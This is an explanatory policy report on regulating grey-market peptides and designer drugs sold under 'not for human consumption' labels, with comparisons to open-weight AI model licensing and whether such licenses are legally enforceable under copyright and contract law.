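These numbers can't measure the effect of the warning letters. The use data are about BPC-157, which the August letters left out, while the FDA's main targets were weight-loss drugs. Demand was also rising for other reasons. Rutschman credits the "Make America Healthy Again" movement, led by Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., with driving up interest since the early 2020s. Demand might have grown faster without the letters, but nobody has the data to show it.

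### What is in the vials, and whom they hurt

Evidence on quality is somewhat better. Gounder cites a preprint covering about 6,400 samples that buyers and sellers had sent to a testing laboratory. In more than a third, the dose differed from the label by more than 10%. The sample was not random and could be biased in either direction, since buyers may send vials they suspect are bad and sellers may send ones they expect to pass. CBS News had only one vial tested, which was labeled as retatrutide and bought for $90 at a Brooklyn corner shop. University of Iowa scientists found filler and 13 bacterial colonies in it but no peptide.

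The evidence of injury is mostly individual reports. Dylan Meetze told Maxmen of feeling "like I was underwater" after three days of using a BPC-157 nasal spray, followed by months of fatigue, anxiety and muscle twitches. Other users have complained on Reddit of panic attacks, blurred vision and burning skin. Kawa's customers reported problems including heart trouble and suicidal thoughts, but some of them had unknowingly taken testosterone, so their cases are weak evidence about peptides.

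The most serious reports come from outside the research-label trade. The FDA received reports of two patients who died after taking illegally compounded retatrutide, according to the Partnership for Safe Medicines' *PSM files Citizen Petition with FDA to stop unsafe compounding* (2026). These reports do not prove that the drug caused the deaths. In 2025 two women needed ventilators after injections that included peptides at an anti-aging festival in Las Vegas. Gounder writes that Nevada's pharmacy board never found out why, because investigators could not obtain the product to test it.

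Clinical research has covered too few people to fill this gap. FDA reviewers counted about 80 people who had received BPC-157 across all human studies. If a side effect affects one user in 100, there is about a 45% chance (0.99 to the power of 80) that none of those 80 people would have it. The lack of recorded harm and the scattered complaints online are therefore both weak evidence about whether BPC-157 is safe.

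### How the government changed course

The change began in April 2026, when the FDA removed 12 of the peptides it had kept since 2023 in "Category 2", its list of compounding ingredients with significant safety risks. Orrick's *FDA Announces Removal of 12 Peptides from Category 2* (2026) warned pharmacies that removal did not amount to permission. The FDA tolerates compounding with substances in "Category 1" while it decides whether to list them permanently. According to ArentFox Schiff's *50 Shades of Legally Gray*, only one of the 12, GHK-Cu, had moved there. The other 11 were in neither category.

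In July the FDA's Pharmacy Compounding Advisory Committee considered seven peptides and voted in favor of six: BPC-157, TB-500, KPV, MOTS-c, Semax and Epitalon. The vote on BPC-157 was 8 to 6. The FDA's scientists had advised against all seven. They reported too little clinical safety information on BPC-157 and no evidence that it treats ulcerative colitis, the use they had examined. Weeks before the meeting, the agency had named eight new committee members. According to Gounder, six of them had ties to the wellness industry.

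The committee can only advise. To add a peptide to the permanent list, the FDA would have to make a formal rule after weighing the substance's chemistry, safety, effectiveness and history of use in pharmacies. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, took a quicker route on October 28 by filing *Enforcement Discretion Policy Regarding 503A Compounding Using Certain Peptide Bulk Drug Substances* (2026), which Kennedy signed. Under the policy, while the FDA works on its rule, HHS does not plan to take enforcement action against doctors, federal facilities or state-licensed pharmacies for compounding the six peptides.

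The notice came from the Secretary's office, whereas the FDA had issued the framework for other ingredients (Steinzor, 2026, *5 Things to Know About HHS's Interim Peptide Compounding Policy*). The Associated Press, cited by Gounder, reported that HHS chose this route after FDA staff would not support a rule deeming the peptides safe.

A pharmacy or doctor must meet several conditions to benefit:

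- Each patient needs an individual prescription.
- The ingredient must come from a manufacturer registered with the FDA.
- A certificate of analysis must accompany the ingredient, with tests of identity, purity, potency and contamination.
- The provider must report serious side effects and quality problems.
- The label must include the words "This is a compounded drug product. Not for resale."

The policy also covers only certain chemical forms of each drug and certain ways of taking it (EconoTimes, *HHS Draft Would Ease Access to Six Peptides Through Enforcement Policy*, 2026).

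Two of these protections were already law before the HHS policy. As *FDA’s Pep(tide) Rally! What Compounders and Industry Need to Know* (Snow and Palmer, 2026) had explained in April, compounding ingredients needed a registered manufacturer and a certificate of analysis. The main change was that pharmacies following the rules no longer had to expect federal action merely for using the six ingredients.

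HHS calls the policy granting this permission a draft, says it binds neither the department nor the public, and may withdraw it if a safety or quality problem appears. The policy does not change the legal status of the six peptides, which remain unapproved.

### The case for the pharmacy route

Will Douglas, a pharmacist who owns Cody Drug in Texas, defended the policy in *People are injecting ‘research use only’ peptides from random websites* (2026). He argues that people are injecting these substances anyway, often with no assurance of what they contain, and that a pharmacy can at least trace its ingredients. Douglas discloses a financial interest, because Cody Drug began dispensing some of the peptides after the announcement.

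In an example Douglas gives, FDA inspectors found problems at a manufacturer in Hangzhou, China, which had not shown that the water in its process was suitable. Cody Drug had used that company's peptides only to develop formulas, and most of its suppliers were able to switch to other manufacturers. A person who orders a vial from a research website would probably never hear about such an inspection. However, the example is Douglas's own account of a business that profits from the policy, and Douglas concedes that not all pharmacies hold themselves to the same standard.

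HHS makes much the same case, presenting the policy as a way to confront "black-market peptides". Scott Brunner, chief executive of the Alliance for Pharmacy Compounding, told NPR's *Trump administration will allow pharmacies to make popular peptides* (2026) that the group welcomed the policy as a "more accountable alternative". Even if the drugs turn out to be useless, the policy seems to have one real benefit, because pharmacies must report serious side effects, whereas grey-market users are left to describe theirs on Reddit.

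### The case against it

Rutschman warns that the six peptides are still unproven and that no regulator evaluates them. Douglas reads Rutschman's article as claiming that the policy would give customers virtually no regulatory protection, and calls its suggestion that pharmacies face little or no regulation "hyperbole". Douglas is right that compounding pharmacies have rules to follow. But HHS acknowledges that the FDA does not review a compounded drug's safety, effectiveness or quality before sale, and that review is the greater part of what most patients would expect from a medicine.

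Gounder points out that the certificate of analysis covers the raw powder and that the policy adds no test of the finished vial. In 2012 the New England Compounding Center, a Massachusetts pharmacy, sent out contaminated steroid injections that sickened 753 people and killed 64. The contamination occurred after the ingredients had reached the pharmacy. Gounder also notes that HHS set no deadline for reporting side effects. HHS needs those reports quickly because it dismissed some of the reviewers' concerns on the ground that nobody had observed the harm. For KPV, it wrote that the reviewers' conclusion reflected "an absence of information".

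The Partnership for Safe Medicines, whose members include pharmacy organizations, doubts that pharmacies will obey the conditions. Shortly before HHS acted, the Partnership bought several of the peptides from four pharmacies in Texas and Pennsylvania, which shipped them to California although compounding them was still illegal. It also cites California's order to a Texas pharmacy that had illegally sent a quarter of a million prescriptions into the state in ten months, though it does not say how many were for peptides. Four purchases cannot show how common such sales were, but they do show that a pharmacy license did not guarantee compliance and that the "supervised" route needs inspectors as well as conditions. The Partnership wants the government to concentrate on prosecuting illegal producers.

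The two sides are partly making different comparisons. Douglas compares a pharmacy's vial with one from an anonymous website, and the pharmacy's is almost certainly better. Gounder, who criticizes the policy, agrees that a licensed pharmacy "beats a corner store". Robert Steinbrook of the consumer group Public Citizen compares the pharmacy's vial with an approved medicine, and wants every peptide to go through the usual approval process. Both can be right, so the policy's overall effect depends on how many people who buy from pharmacies under it would otherwise have bought from a website, and how many would not have taken the drug at all.

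The policy could reduce website sales or bring in new users, and there is no evidence yet on which it will do. Hims & Hers, a telehealth company, plans to sell BPC-157 and may reach people who would never have ordered a research chemical. Supply may also be too small to draw many buyers from the websites, because the policy leaves out the larger "outsourcing facilities" that make drugs in volume. Joshua Fritzler, who runs a compounding business in Florida, told NPR that his business would probably make only one of the six peptides, in small quantities, and that all the eligible pharmacies in the country could not meet demand.

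Developers of open-weight models would find it harder still to attract users to a supervised service. A pharmacy gives a cautious buyer some assurance about the contents of the vial, which the website does not. But a downloaded model is an exact copy of what the developer published, so someone who wants to avoid monitoring pays for hardware and loses some convenience, but does not have to accept a worse product.

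### What remains unsettled

Steinzor reports that Jeff Cohen, a cofounder of the American Peptide Association, told Reuters that states might keep their own restrictions rather than follow HHS. States that do follow HHS will have to supervise the pharmacies, and Law360's *Peptide Sales Put State Pharmacy Enforcement In Focus* raises the question of whether they have the capacity. The advisory committee was due to review five more peptides in February 2027.

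The policy protects only licensed providers, so the online sellers gained nothing from it. But the McDermott lawyers thought it was unclear whether the FDA would pursue websites that sell the six peptides.

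## How analogue-drug laws dealt with "not for human consumption"

Sellers label designer drugs "not for human consumption" to avoid one condition of the US Analogue Act of 1986, that the substance be intended for human consumption. The US later changed its rules of evidence to deal with the disclaimer, while Ireland, the UK and New Zealand wrote new kinds of law.

### The tests in the Analogue Act

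The Act compares a substance with the drugs in Schedules I and II, the two most restricted classes under US law. Its definition of an analogue has three branches:

1. The chemical structure is substantially similar to that of a Schedule I or II drug.
2. The stimulant, depressant or hallucinogenic effect on the central nervous system is substantially similar to that of such a drug, or greater.
3. The person accused represents or intends the substance to have such an effect.

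The branches of the definition are joined by "or," so meeting one might be enough. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), however, the government accepted that it had to prove the first branch and either the second or the third, and the Supreme Court assumed this without deciding it. On that reading, a compound that resembles nothing in the two schedules falls outside the Act, however strong it is. The definition also doesn't specify how far a chemist may alter a molecule before it stops being "substantially similar."

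A substance that meets the definition counts as a Schedule I drug only if it is intended for human consumption. That condition presumably protects chemical suppliers, who may have good reasons to sell a compound that resembles a banned drug.

### What McFadden had to know

In 2011, investigators in Charlottesville, Virginia, began looking into a video store that sold "bath salts", powders with effects like those of cocaine or methamphetamine. According to the Supreme Court's opinion, the store's owner bought them from Stephen McFadden for $15 a gram and resold them for $30 to $70. McFadden's products had names such as "Speed" and "The New Up", and he compared them to cocaine and crystal meth. Many carried the words "not for human consumption". Others had a label that listed controlled substances and said the product contained none of them or their analogues.

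The owner agreed to cooperate and made five purchases from McFadden under the investigators' control. Chemists found MDPV, methylone and 4-MEC in the powders. A jury convicted McFadden on eight counts of distributing analogues and one of conspiracy, so it did not believe the powders were for the bath, despite the disclaimer.

The appeal was about whether McFadden had to know the substance was controlled. The trial judge had not told jurors that this knowledge was required. The judge had told them that McFadden must have knowingly distributed a substance with effects substantially similar to a controlled drug's, and must have intended people to consume it. The appeals court upheld the convictions, reasoning that intent about human consumption was the only mental state the Act required.

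The Supreme Court disagreed. Justice Thomas wrote that prosecutors must prove the seller knew he was dealing with "a controlled substance", and that they can do so in two ways:

- They can show that the seller knew the substance was controlled, either by name or as an analogue, even if he did not know what it was.
- They can show that he knew which analogue he was selling, including the features that make it one, even if he had no idea that the law covered it.

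The Court sent the case back so that the appeals court could decide whether the faulty instruction had made any difference.

The ruling makes some prosecutions harder. The Court rejected the government's argument that a seller need only know the product was illegal under some law, so a shopkeeper who thought he was merely breaking the labeling rules for medicines would lack the required knowledge. The ruling is less of an obstacle to prosecuting an importer who orders a compound by its chemical name and knows what it does. Prosecutors may also rely on circumstantial evidence, such as a defendant hiding the product, evading the police, or knowing that customs officers seize it.

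McFadden's second type of label could help the prosecution. Few people who sell bath products have heard of controlled substance analogues, so labelling a packet as free of them suggests that the seller had read about the Act.

Chief Justice Roberts agreed with the result but thought the second route too favorable to the government when a drug is obscure. He argued that a person can know exactly what a substance is without knowing that it is controlled, and that this ignorance should be a defense. He gave the example of two cough suppressants, dextromethorphan and hydrocodone, of which only hydrocodone is a controlled substance. He also argued that the Court's remarks on this point were unnecessary to its decision and should not bind later courts.

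### The 2018 rule on labels

Congress addressed the disclaimer directly in October 2018. The amended section, published on the government's website as govinfo's *Treatment of controlled substance analogues*, now lists evidence that may show whether a seller intended a substance for human consumption:

- its marketing, advertising and labeling;
- how well it is known to work for the advertised purpose;
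- the difference between its price and the usual price of what it claims to be;
- diversion from legitimate channels, or secret importing, manufacture or distribution;
- whether the defendant knew, or should have known, that people would inject, inhale or swallow it;
- whether anyone made or sold it with the intent to avoid existing drug laws.

Courts may also consider other relevant evidence. Under the section, evidence that nobody marketed, advertised or labeled the substance for human consumption, "by itself, shall not be sufficient to establish" that it was not intended for that use.

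The label is still evidence, and it appears first on the list, but the seller can no longer argue that it settles the matter. The government must still convince a jury beyond reasonable doubt. Juries were already rejecting the seller's argument, as McFadden's did in Virginia and another did in the Duluth case described earlier, so the amendment probably confirmed existing practice more than it changed it. The amendment also does not change the ruling in *McFadden*. Prosecutors must still prove actual knowledge of a controlled substance, because the phrase "should have known" concerns whether people would consume the product.

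### A packet of jewelry cleaner

Suppose a wholesaler supplies gas stations with half-gram foil packets of white powder called Silver Dawn. The packets are labeled "jewelry cleaner" on the front and "not for human consumption" on the back. The powder is a new compound that differs from MDPV, now a Schedule I drug, by one carbon atom. A packet costs $25, while a bottle of ordinary jewelry cleaner costs $8. The wholesaler has texted shopkeepers that the powder is "like the old stuff but stronger".

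**Distribution.** This is the easy part. Investigators can buy packets themselves and collect the delivery records.

A chemist for the prosecution would compare the structures of the two molecules and point out how little has changed. A defense chemist might reply that one carbon atom can alter how a molecule behaves in the body. The jury would have to choose between them, though a change this small favors the prosecution.

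Nobody has tested Silver Dawn's effect in a clinical trial. Prosecutors might use laboratory tests on cells or animals, but they could avoid the scientific dispute by relying on the third branch. The text message represents the powder as stronger than "the old stuff", which is a claim about its effect if the shopkeepers understood "the old stuff" to mean MDPV.

The powder does not clean silver, costs three times as much as a product that does, and is sold in an amount better suited to a drug user than a jeweler. Under the 2018 rule, a "not for human consumption" label cannot by itself outweigh this evidence that the powder was meant to be consumed.

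**Knowledge.** Suppose the wholesaler had emailed a factory asking for "a legal replacement for MDPV". He would argue that the email proves he thought the product was lawful. That belief would not help him under the Court's second route if he knew how similar the product's structure and effect were to MDPV's, though it might on Roberts's view.

A gas station clerk who sells the packets believing they are jewelry cleaner commits no crime under the Act. If the clerk keeps them under the counter for customers who ask for them by name, prosecutors have some circumstantial evidence that the clerk knew otherwise.

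The disclaimer is one of the wholesaler's weaker defenses. The wholesaler would have a stronger one if the molecule were changed further, so that a jury could no longer find it substantially similar to any scheduled drug.

### A new compound after each ban

Chemists have followed that plan on a large scale. The European Union Drugs Agency (EUDA) runs an early warning system for new psychoactive substances, a category that includes analogue drugs and other recent inventions. At the end of 2025 the agency was monitoring 1,050 of them, according to its *European Drug Report 2026*. Fifty had appeared in Europe for the first time that year, about one a week.

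HHC shows how slow the official response can be. It is a semi-synthetic cannabinoid, made by chemically modifying compounds from the cannabis plant. It reached Europe in 2022, where sellers marketed it as a legal alternative to cannabis, but it did not come under international control until December 2025. By then, European countries had identified 40 semi-synthetic cannabinoids, and users could buy replacements such as HHC acetate and HHC-P.

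Among opioids, the replacements have been deadly. Since 2019, nitazenes have largely displaced fentanyl derivatives in Europe, and another family, the orphines, has followed. Both can be hundreds of times more potent than heroin. In July 2025 China, an important source country, banned nitazenes as a group. EUDA sees early signs that the ban may substantially cut supplies to Europe, and names orphines as one possible substitute. Five EU countries reported 18 deaths with confirmed exposure to orphines between June 2024 and January 2026. Euronews (2026) reports more than 30 deaths linked to nine orphines, but does not require confirmed exposure in each case.

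Bans have some effect, especially generic ones, which cover a whole chemical family instead of naming each member. After China imposed a generic ban on synthetic cannabinoids in July 2021, the compounds that had dominated the European market became much scarcer, though there are now signs that producers have moved to Europe. Fewer new substances are also appearing. The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) reports that 101 appeared for the first time in 2014. In 2025 the number was 50, and EUDA attributes the fall partly to legal controls.

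The trade can stay large even when fewer new compounds appear. In 2024, EU authorities recorded 55 tonnes of these drugs, seized or imported, which was the fifth record in a row. Five substances made up almost 90% of it. Producers need little variety as long as a few compounds sell well and remain legal somewhere.

### Ireland's two attempts

Ireland first banned a list of substances, then introduced a general ban within a few months. By May 2010 the country had 102 "head shops" selling these drugs openly, one for every 45,000 people. That month the government added more than 100 substances to its list of banned drugs. About half the shops closed, but many of the others switched to unlisted substances, according to Trinity College Dublin's *Study Shows Significant Fall in Use of ‘Headshop’ Drugs among Young People*.

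The Criminal Justice (Psychoactive Substances) Act took effect on August 23. It has no list of substances and no test of chemical similarity. It keeps the phrase "human consumption", but liability depends on the seller's awareness of the buyer's purpose. A shopkeeper commits an offense by selling a psychoactive substance while "knowing or being reckless as to whether" it is for people to consume. Being reckless means, roughly, seeing the risk and going ahead anyway. Labeling the product plant food therefore does little to protect a shopkeeper who can see that customers aren't buying it for plants.

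The justice minister told parliament that only 11 head shops remained open by October 7, and that the police did not suspect any of them of selling harmful psychoactive products (Oireachtas, *Dail Eireann debate. Written answer 337*, 2010). Bobby Smyth, lead author of a study of the ban, told Irish Legal News that there were early concerns that prosecutors would struggle to prove a new substance was psychoactive (*Controversial ban on new psychoactive substances succeeds in reducing health problems*). The shop owners decided not to test this in court, and Smyth knew of only one or two prosecutions.

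Researchers disagree about the effect on users. The Trinity study found a significant fall in young people's use of head-shop drugs. *Closure of head shops reduced drug harm* (IrishHealthPro, 2020) reports that another team at the same university found a decline in drug-related emergency hospital admissions after the closures. But Bingham (2014), in *Emerald experiment*, argued that drug users merely switched to other substances or suppliers. Connolly (2012), in *Impact of legislation to control head shops*, describes drug-policy researcher Peter Reuter's review of international responses as extremely critical of the Irish approach.

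These claims are partly compatible. Closing high-street shops could easily deter curious teenagers while making little difference to people who already know a dealer. The May list and the August Act also came only three months apart, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to any improvement. A minister told Ireland's parliament that nobody had formally evaluated the approach (Oireachtas, 2016).

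### What the UK ban changed

The UK's Psychoactive Substances Act came into force on May 26, 2016. It prohibits producing, supplying, importing or exporting any substance for human consumption that is "capable of producing a psychoactive effect in a person who consumes it". A substance has such an effect if it stimulates or depresses the central nervous system and so alters mental functioning or emotional state. The maximum sentence is seven years. Possession for personal use is an offense only in prisons and other custodial settings.

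Coffee and wine meet that definition, so Parliament exempted them, along with tobacco, food, medicines and drugs already controlled under the Misuse of Drugs Act. It also exempted health care and research. By 2018, the Home Office, the ministry responsible for drug policy, had found no evidence that the ban had harmed any of these lawful trades.

Some defendants soon claimed an exemption by arguing that their canisters of nitrous oxide, which is an anesthetic as well as a party drug, were medicinal products. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument because the manufacturer had not made the canisters for medical use and the sellers meant to supply them purely for recreation. Although the law no longer depended on chemical similarity, the court still had to consider purpose to decide whether an exemption applied.

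Open sales mostly stopped. Six months after the ban began, police forces reported that 31 head shops had shut and 332 retailers no longer sold the drugs. Before the ban, the National Crime Agency had identified 104 ordinary UK websites selling them. Owners took down 38, another 30 closed for business or dropped the products, and 17 announced a move elsewhere in the EU. The agency suspended seven of the remaining 19, but the other 12 had domains it could not suspend. Only three of those 12 were still active in August 2017.

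The review's figures on use and harm are more mixed:

| Measure | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| People aged 16 to 59 who used these drugs in the past year, England and Wales | 244,000 (2015/16) | 143,000 (2016/17) |
| People aged 16 to 24 who did so | 162,000 (2015/16) | 75,000 (2016/17) |
| Calls about them to the national poisons service | 464 (year to May 2016) | 143 (year to May 2017) |
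| Adults in treatment for them in prisons and other secure settings, England | 3,609 (2015/16) | 4,816 (2016/17) |
| Deaths involving them, England and Wales | 42 (year to April 2016) | 30 (year to April 2017) |
| Deaths involving them, Scotland | 125 (year to April 2016) | 304 (year to April 2017) |

The fall in use looks real, rather than a sign that respondents became less willing to admit using a banned product. Nearly all of it was among people who told the same survey that they took other illegal drugs, and they had little reason to hide one more. The share of this group using the new substances dropped from 7.7% to 4.2%. However, overall use of other drugs did not fall, and use of nitrous oxide did not change noticeably. The survey also misses people who are homeless or in prison, among whom use of synthetic cannabinoids was heaviest.

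The deaths are harder to interpret. The numbers for England and Wales are too small to show a trend. Most of the increase in Scotland came from etizolam, a sedative related to Valium, which was involved in 100 deaths in the first year and 259 in the second. Most of the Scottish deaths also involved other drugs, such as heroin or methadone. Etizolam still reached people at high risk after the ban, but these figures cannot show whether the ban increased deaths.

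Much of the trade moved to the street. Homelessness workers in Manchester reported that dealers appeared almost immediately, often close to the former head shops. Among users in England and Wales, the share who had last bought from a shop fell from 25% to 13%, and the share who had bought from a stranger rose from 2% to 8%. The comparison is rough because the survey had begun to count nitrous oxide in the same question. A Scottish drugs charity reported that the average price of a gram of synthetic cannabinoid had risen from £7 to £12 over three years. Higher prices probably put off casual users more than dependent ones.

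The ban was also meant to end the "cat and mouse" game, on the theory that nobody would bother to invent a substance that was illegal from the start. But the government's forensic program found eight new substances in 2016/17, the same number as the year before. The Home Office suggests that sellers still gain by staying off the Misuse of Drugs Act's list, because that Act's penalties are heavier, and that chemists who supply a world market still want to evade other countries' laws.

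*Psychoactive substances act* (2018), by Transform, which campaigns for the legal regulation of drugs, called the review an admission of "extensive failure". This seems too harsh, given how far use fell among young adults, but Transform was right that street dealers had taken over much of the trade and that new drugs kept arriving. *The United Kingdom's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (Humphries, 2022), a later review of the evidence, also found a gap between politically expedient legislation and actual harm reduction.

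It is unclear how much the Act itself did to close the shops, because police and local trading standards officers had been acting against them well before it took effect. Shops in Northern Ireland had stopped selling the drugs after action under ordinary consumer protection rules, and retail sales in Scotland had almost ended after an operation in October 2015. One English officer recalled that 14 of the 24 shops in his area closed before the police could deliver a warning letter. England and Wales had 215 prosecutions under the Act in 2017, compared with about 42,000 under the Misuse of Drugs Act. The threat of a clear law was enough for most shops, because they had an address and something to lose.

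### New Zealand's approval scheme

New Zealand took a different approach in July 2013 with its Psychoactive Substances Act, which makes every new psychoactive product illegal unless a regulator has approved it as low risk. A label stating the product's purpose hardly matters, because the seller must show that the product is low risk before selling it.

At the time, corner shops and liquor stores were selling 200 to 300 unregulated substances. The government let some existing products stay on sale under interim approvals while officials wrote the detailed rules. According to the NZ Drug Foundation's *Our psycho psychoactive legislation*, this interim period was added to the bill late so that there would still be an industry for the scheme to regulate. It also reports that the regulator was short of resources and made few decisions.

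In May 2014 the New Zealand Parliament ended the arrangement by passing the *Psychoactive Substances Amendment Act 2014*, which revoked every interim approval and ordered a recall. The Act also stopped applicants from using animal tests to show that a product was safe. Scoop's *Psychoactive Substances Amendment Act passed* reported that Tony Ryall, a government minister, said such testing was justifiable for medicines but not for recreational drugs.

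That left applicants with almost no way to succeed. Some of the harms they had to rule out, such as harm to an unborn child, had no accepted non-animal test. The regulator thought it "unlikely" that anyone could show low risk without animal tests, according to TalkingDrugs' *New Zealand regulation of new psychoactive substances doomed to fail*. In about March 2018, the New Zealand Ministry of Health's register listed no approved products and no applications, so a scheme designed to create a legal market had become a total ban.

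New Zealand Law Society's *Legal high act failing to meet objectives* summarizes the ministry's own review, which concluded that the Act had not achieved its purpose of protecting health. Convictions under the Act rose from seven in 2013 to 172 in 2017, of which 99 were of Māori. Seizures of synthetic cannabis rose from 105 in 2014 to 501 in 2017. Officials provisionally attributed 40 to 45 deaths to psychoactive substances. But the New Zealand record is poor evidence against approval schemes in general, because nobody ever tested a product under this one.

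### Purpose, effect and exemptions

When a law depends on the seller's stated purpose, the seller's cheapest response is to state a different one. A new label costs a few cents, while disproving the purpose it states can take undercover purchases, a chemist and a trial. The 2018 amendment only reduces the seller's advantage, because prosecutors still have to gather evidence beyond the label.

A law that depends on effect removes this option but covers far more than legislators want to ban. The UK's definition would be absurdly broad without its exemptions. Those worked fairly well because the lawful products were familiar and easy to name, and a short list that included caffeine and alcohol covered most of them.

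Legislators would find this much harder with AI models. A model that can find security flaws for a criminal can also find them for the company trying to fix them, so a ban defined by that ability would cover both uses. An exemption for defenders would have to depend on who is using the model and why, which would bring back the question of purpose. The Irish test depends on what a supplier knew or ignored about the buyer. It suits a shopkeeper serving a customer, but it would rarely catch a developer who publishes weights for anyone to download, because the developer usually knows nothing about who downloads them. An approval scheme would avoid the question of purpose, but, as in New Zealand, it would amount to a ban unless developers had an accepted way to show that a model was safe enough.

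## Whether a model license is legally binding

Unlike a drug label, a model license has no general statute behind it, so a developer who wants to enforce its terms has to sue, usually under copyright or contract law. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, expect most developers to face "an uphill battle" in such a suit.

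No developer appears to have sued over harmful use of its model. Any answer about whether a model license is binding therefore has to draw on cases about software, song lyrics and social media posts, which makes it less certain than the drug law.

### Permission and promises

Copyright gives an owner the exclusive right to copy, adapt and distribute a work, and a license permits others to do some of those things. If the permission depends on a condition and the user breaks that condition, the permission lapses and the user's copying becomes infringement. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a federal appeals court held that the terms of an open-source license could be "enforceable copyright conditions". Enforcing a license through copyright suits a developer well because copyright applies to everyone, including people who never agreed to the license.

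Some license terms, though, are covenants (promises) rather than conditions, and breaking one gives the owner a contract claim at most. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), which concerned a program that played World of Warcraft automatically, another appeals court held that breaking a license term infringes copyright only if the term is linked to one of the owner's exclusive rights. It treated the game's ban on automated play as a covenant.

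A rule about crediting the author when copying is tied to the owner's rights under copyright. A ban on harassing people with a model's output is much less closely tied to them, since copyright does not cover harassment. One license for code-writing models makes compliance "a condition to the grants", which is the right wording under *Jacobsen*, but a court following *MDY* might still treat the license's use restrictions as promises rather than conditions.

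A contract claim avoids that problem, but it requires an agreement and can be brought only against people who agreed. Copyright law can also override the claim.

### Whether anyone owns the weights

The copyright route assumes that the developer owns a copyright in the weights. Henderson and Lemley think it probably does not, for two reasons.

One argument against copyright in model weights is that US copyright requires a human author. In 2023 the US Copyright Office said it would not register work that a machine produces without creative input from a person. It compared prompting an AI system to giving instructions to a commissioned artist, who then decides how to carry them out. Training is similar, on this argument, because engineers choose the data and the method, but an automated process sets the billions of numbers in the weights file.

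The other reason is that copyright does not cover a procedure, process or method of operation, however someone writes it down. Weights are close to a pure procedure, because they specify the calculations that turn an input into an output.

The developer's best argument is an analogy to ordinary software. Courts have protected object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, since the 1980s, although hardly anyone can read it. Someone who downloads weights copies the whole file, just as a software pirate does. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights. That seems right for most of the file, but less clearly so for the parts that engineers adjust by hand to change a particular behavior. Such edits affect only a small share of what a model does.

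No court has settled whether a model license is legally binding, and copyright in model weights seems unlikely. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusions in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*.

A developer could try to claim copyright in something other than the weights. It might own a copyright in its selection of training data, but US law protects a selection only if it is creative, and scraping most of the public internet is not. Even a protected dataset would not give the developer rights in the model unless the model were substantially similar to the dataset. The software that runs the model is probably protected, but users can switch to other programs that load the same weights.

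The developer could also write some text, train the model until it memorizes that text, and then argue that anyone who copies the weights copies the text too. Henderson and Lemley doubt that any company would try this, because authors and publishers are using the same argument against AI companies. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) explains that if one of Meta's Llama 3 models legally contains a copy of a book, downloading its weights to a company server makes another copy. The Copyright Office considers anything contained in weights a fixed copy, though the paper notes that the Office cited no case in support. A German court held that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorized song lyrics, according to eWEEK's *German Court Ruling Could Change AI's Tune*.

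Those rulings and opinions concern the rights of songwriters and authors, and give the developer no rights. A person who downloads a model could conceivably infringe a songwriter's copyright without infringing any right of the model's developer.

### Who has agreed to the terms

Without copyright protection, a developer has to show that the user made a contract. US courts enforce most online terms if the user had reasonable notice of them. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, enforces terms that a user must click to accept, but not terms that are merely posted on a website. It sometimes enforces terms when a notice beside a sign-in button tells users that they accept them by continuing.

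The official download pages for Llama and Stable Diffusion, a family of image models, require users to click to accept the license. Someone who downloads the weights there has probably made a contract, even if they didn't read the license.

Courts can sometimes infer agreement from behavior. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* that a federal judge found Anthropic bound by Reddit's user agreement, citing 100,000 alleged visits by the company's bots. Reddit had sued over the collection of its posts for AI training. A company that visits a site that often can't easily claim it didn't know the terms, but a single download from a stranger's page is much weaker evidence of agreement.

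A license is harder to enforce against people who get a model second-hand. Researchers regularly re-upload models with the license changed or missing, and a contract does not bind someone who never saw it. Courts generally dislike restrictions that pass with a product from owner to owner. Henderson and Lemley note that the exceptions mostly involve terms that accompany a particular item and that each new user sees. A license file in the same folder as the weights might come close to that, but only if everyone who passes the weights on includes the file.

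### When copyright law overrides a contract

Even a user who clicked "I Accept" may have a defense, because contract law is state law, and federal copyright law preempts, or overrides, state-law claims that would duplicate or conflict with it. Express preemption comes from a section of the Copyright Act that abolishes state-law rights equivalent to copyright. Conflict preemption is broader and defeats state-law claims that would obstruct the Act's purposes.

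To decide whether copyright law expressly preempts a claim, most courts ask whether the claim has an "extra element" that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim. The federal appeals courts disagree about whether a person's agreement to a contract is such an element.

In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit enforced a license that restricted the use of material copyright did not protect. ProCD sold a database of telephone listings with a license in the box that barred commercial use, and Zeidenberg put the listings online commercially. Judge Easterbrook reasoned that a contract affects only the parties, while copyright restricts everyone. On that view, copyright law almost never overrides a contract. Many courts have followed it, including five appeals courts by one 2017 count. The Ninth Circuit was among the five, but Henderson and Lemley now think it may be moving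 away from that view.

The Second Circuit, in New York, took a different view in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius runs a website where fans transcribe song lyrics. It accused Google of breaching the site's terms of service by showing the transcriptions in search results. Genius did not own the lyrics, so it could not sue for copyright infringement. The court held that the contract claim was really an attempt to control copying, and rejected it.

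*X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024) went further. Bright Data had collected public posts from the social network X and sold them. Judge Alsup, a federal trial judge in California, relied on conflict preemption and found that X's claims would obstruct copyright law in three ways:

- X had only a non-exclusive license from the people who wrote the posts, yet it wanted to exclude others from copying them, which only an owner can do.
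- Enforcing the terms would have abolished fair use, the right to copy for certain purposes without permission, for anyone who used the site.
- X would have gained control over material that Congress left free for all, such as usernames and counts of likes.

Alsup distinguished these mass terms from a negotiated contract between two sophisticated companies. The law firm Skadden's *District Court Adopts Broad View of Copyright Preemption in Data Scraping Case* (2024) said the decision arguably departed significantly from years of cases about the extra element.

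A developer can't avoid preemption by conceding that nobody owns the weights. Most courts apply preemption to any material of the kind copyright deals with, even if that material is unprotected, because Congress deliberately left facts and ideas unprotected. In 2004, however, one appeals court held that ideas fall outside copyright's subject matter, so copyright law does not override a claim about them. A developer might use that decision by arguing that weights are purely a process. Henderson and Lemley think the decision contradicts the statute and hope other courts will ignore it.

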